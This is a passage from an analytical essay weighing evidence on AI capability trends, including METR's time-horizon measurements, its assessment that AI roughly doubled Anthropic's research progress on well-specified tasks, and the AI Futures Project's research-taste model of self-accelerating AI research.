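The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested part of this objection. He carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final estimates and counted failed attempts, which METR had left out. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether stronger professionals had timed the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, because METR hasn't released the data. Witkin's worry about specialists is therefore still open, but his broader claim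 that we can learn almost nothing from the graph looks too strong.

The measurement is also running short of tasks hard enough for recent models. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling error had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and warned that results now depend more on choices in the analysis. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

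### Judgement in METR's newest tests

In November, METR published new measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models continued to improve exponentially on some of the other measurements.

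Designing a useful test is similar to choosing a problem, since the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. A score of zero is evidence that the ability to choose problems lags far behind coding. It doesn't show that the ability has stopped improving, because one measurement can't show a trend. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was also close to zero a year before it passed 40%. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him, and that understanding them will take much more work.

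These results suggest that the gap is mostly a discount, perhaps a growing one, when somebody has already defined the task. For whole organisations a bottleneck fits better, since releases and finished features rose far less than the amount of code. A limit would matter most for judgement about what to work on, but there isn't yet enough data to tell whether AI faces a limit there or has just started improving later.

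### AI research that speeds itself up

The most dramatic forecasts depend on automating AI research. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate further without any change in the rest of the economy. AI research is also a favourable case for automation because much of the work is code, experiments produce numbers, and the company that does the research uses the results.

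Until recently the main evidence was what AI companies said about themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, in a public report in August 2026, described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

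METR published its own assessment in November, after an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report separately. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

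A doubling is a large effect, and it gives anyone who dismissed the idea that AI could speed up AI research good reason to revise that view. But the measure of progress is Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, and according to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that progress had doubled on *well-specified* tasks. So AI has roughly doubled the speed at which models get better at passing checks. This leaves open whether it has also doubled progress on abilities the checks miss, such as designing a useful test.

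People also still direct the work. METR found that most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI is speeding up research but that it is hard to say by how much. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he relays METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

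This division of labour explains how research can speed up even though AI's judgement is poor. The researcher decides what to try, which largely determines I and W in the formula for expected value, and AI does the part that a check covers. The gap therefore casts less doubt on forecasts that AI will speed up research than on forecasts that it will replace researchers.

### What limits the speed-up

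Staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, but the pace of progress had only doubled. If both numbers were right and nothing else had changed, about 45% of the work would be no faster than before, because doing the other 55% 12 times as fast roughly doubles the overall speed. The part that is no faster could be judgement, or the wait for experiments to finish.

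The 12 is not very reliable, however. It comes from informal polls and interviews, only people who had used the model answered, and the model is so new that much of its effect may not show up in the scores yet. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and people's poor calibration on similar surveys. The same objections apply to these polls.

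METR reported that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop the acceleration. This finding is important because such a bottleneck would defeat the forecast, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help competitors go faster, is credible, and it would apply whether or not the evidence supported METR's finding.

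The acceleration has other possible explanations. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. This is in tension with METR's conclusion, but the two could be partly reconciled if the extra money went to staff and experiments instead of larger training runs. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its rivals.

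### Research judgement in the AI Futures Project's model

The best-known forecast of self-accelerating research comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast starts from METR's horizons, which, Witkin reports, the group has called the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. An early milestone in the forecast is the "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's programming.

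The date of that milestone depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later one takes equally long, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 10% more time, ten take 64 months. According to METR's note on limitations, the model's parameter for this can move the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it.

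The group models judgement separately from coding skill, so it doesn't assume that an excellent programmer is an excellent researcher. It calls this judgement research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, progress depends roughly on the number of experiments multiplied by the taste of whoever chooses them. Coding increases the number of experiments, but with diminishing returns, because experiments also need computing power.

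In an invented example, a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and learns something useful from ten. Automating the code lets it run 150, the most its chips can handle. If AI is no better than the staff at choosing experiments, 15 are useful and the gain stops at 50%. If AI's taste improves until a fifth of the experiments are useful, the laboratory gets 30, three times as many as at the start. So the model includes the bottleneck that sceptics describe, but AI gets past it because its taste improves along with its other abilities.

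The forecast of very rapid progress depends heavily on that assumption, and the gap between passing checks and doing valuable work weakens the forecast most here. Developers can train models to code using tests, but the equivalent check for research taste is whether a research direction proved worthwhile, which may take months and a lot of computing to learn. Taste might still improve through general training, as have other skills that models weren't directly trained on, and an AI company can collect examples of good and bad research decisions from its own records. METR's result on test design suggests that models' taste is well below that of METR's staff today, but it doesn't measure how fast taste is improving.

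Naam's figures and METR's assessment seem to conflict on this group's record. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can now do by more than a factor of 100. thezvi reads the measured acceleration of research as several months ahead of the scenario. These can both be true if research speeds up mainly because people hand AI many short pieces of work. In that case, the length of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to acceleration, and the scenario may have been roughly right about the speed-up for the wrong reason. The group's defenders can also point to its warning that METR's task lengths might differ greatly from those of real tasks.

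thezvi concludes from METR's report that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement, with no human contribution, less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that the people who now choose the experiments can drop out without slowing anything down, and the doubling that METR measured happened while they were still there. OpenAI's stated goal, an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, allows somewhat longer.

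Sceptics have often underestimated AI, which is a fair reason to discount their confidence. thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known analyst, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. The Planned Obsolescence blogger, who works at METR, made predictions for 2026 on 14 January and wrote the following month that those for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Because checks are plentiful in software, that error is weak evidence about how quickly AI's judgement will improve.
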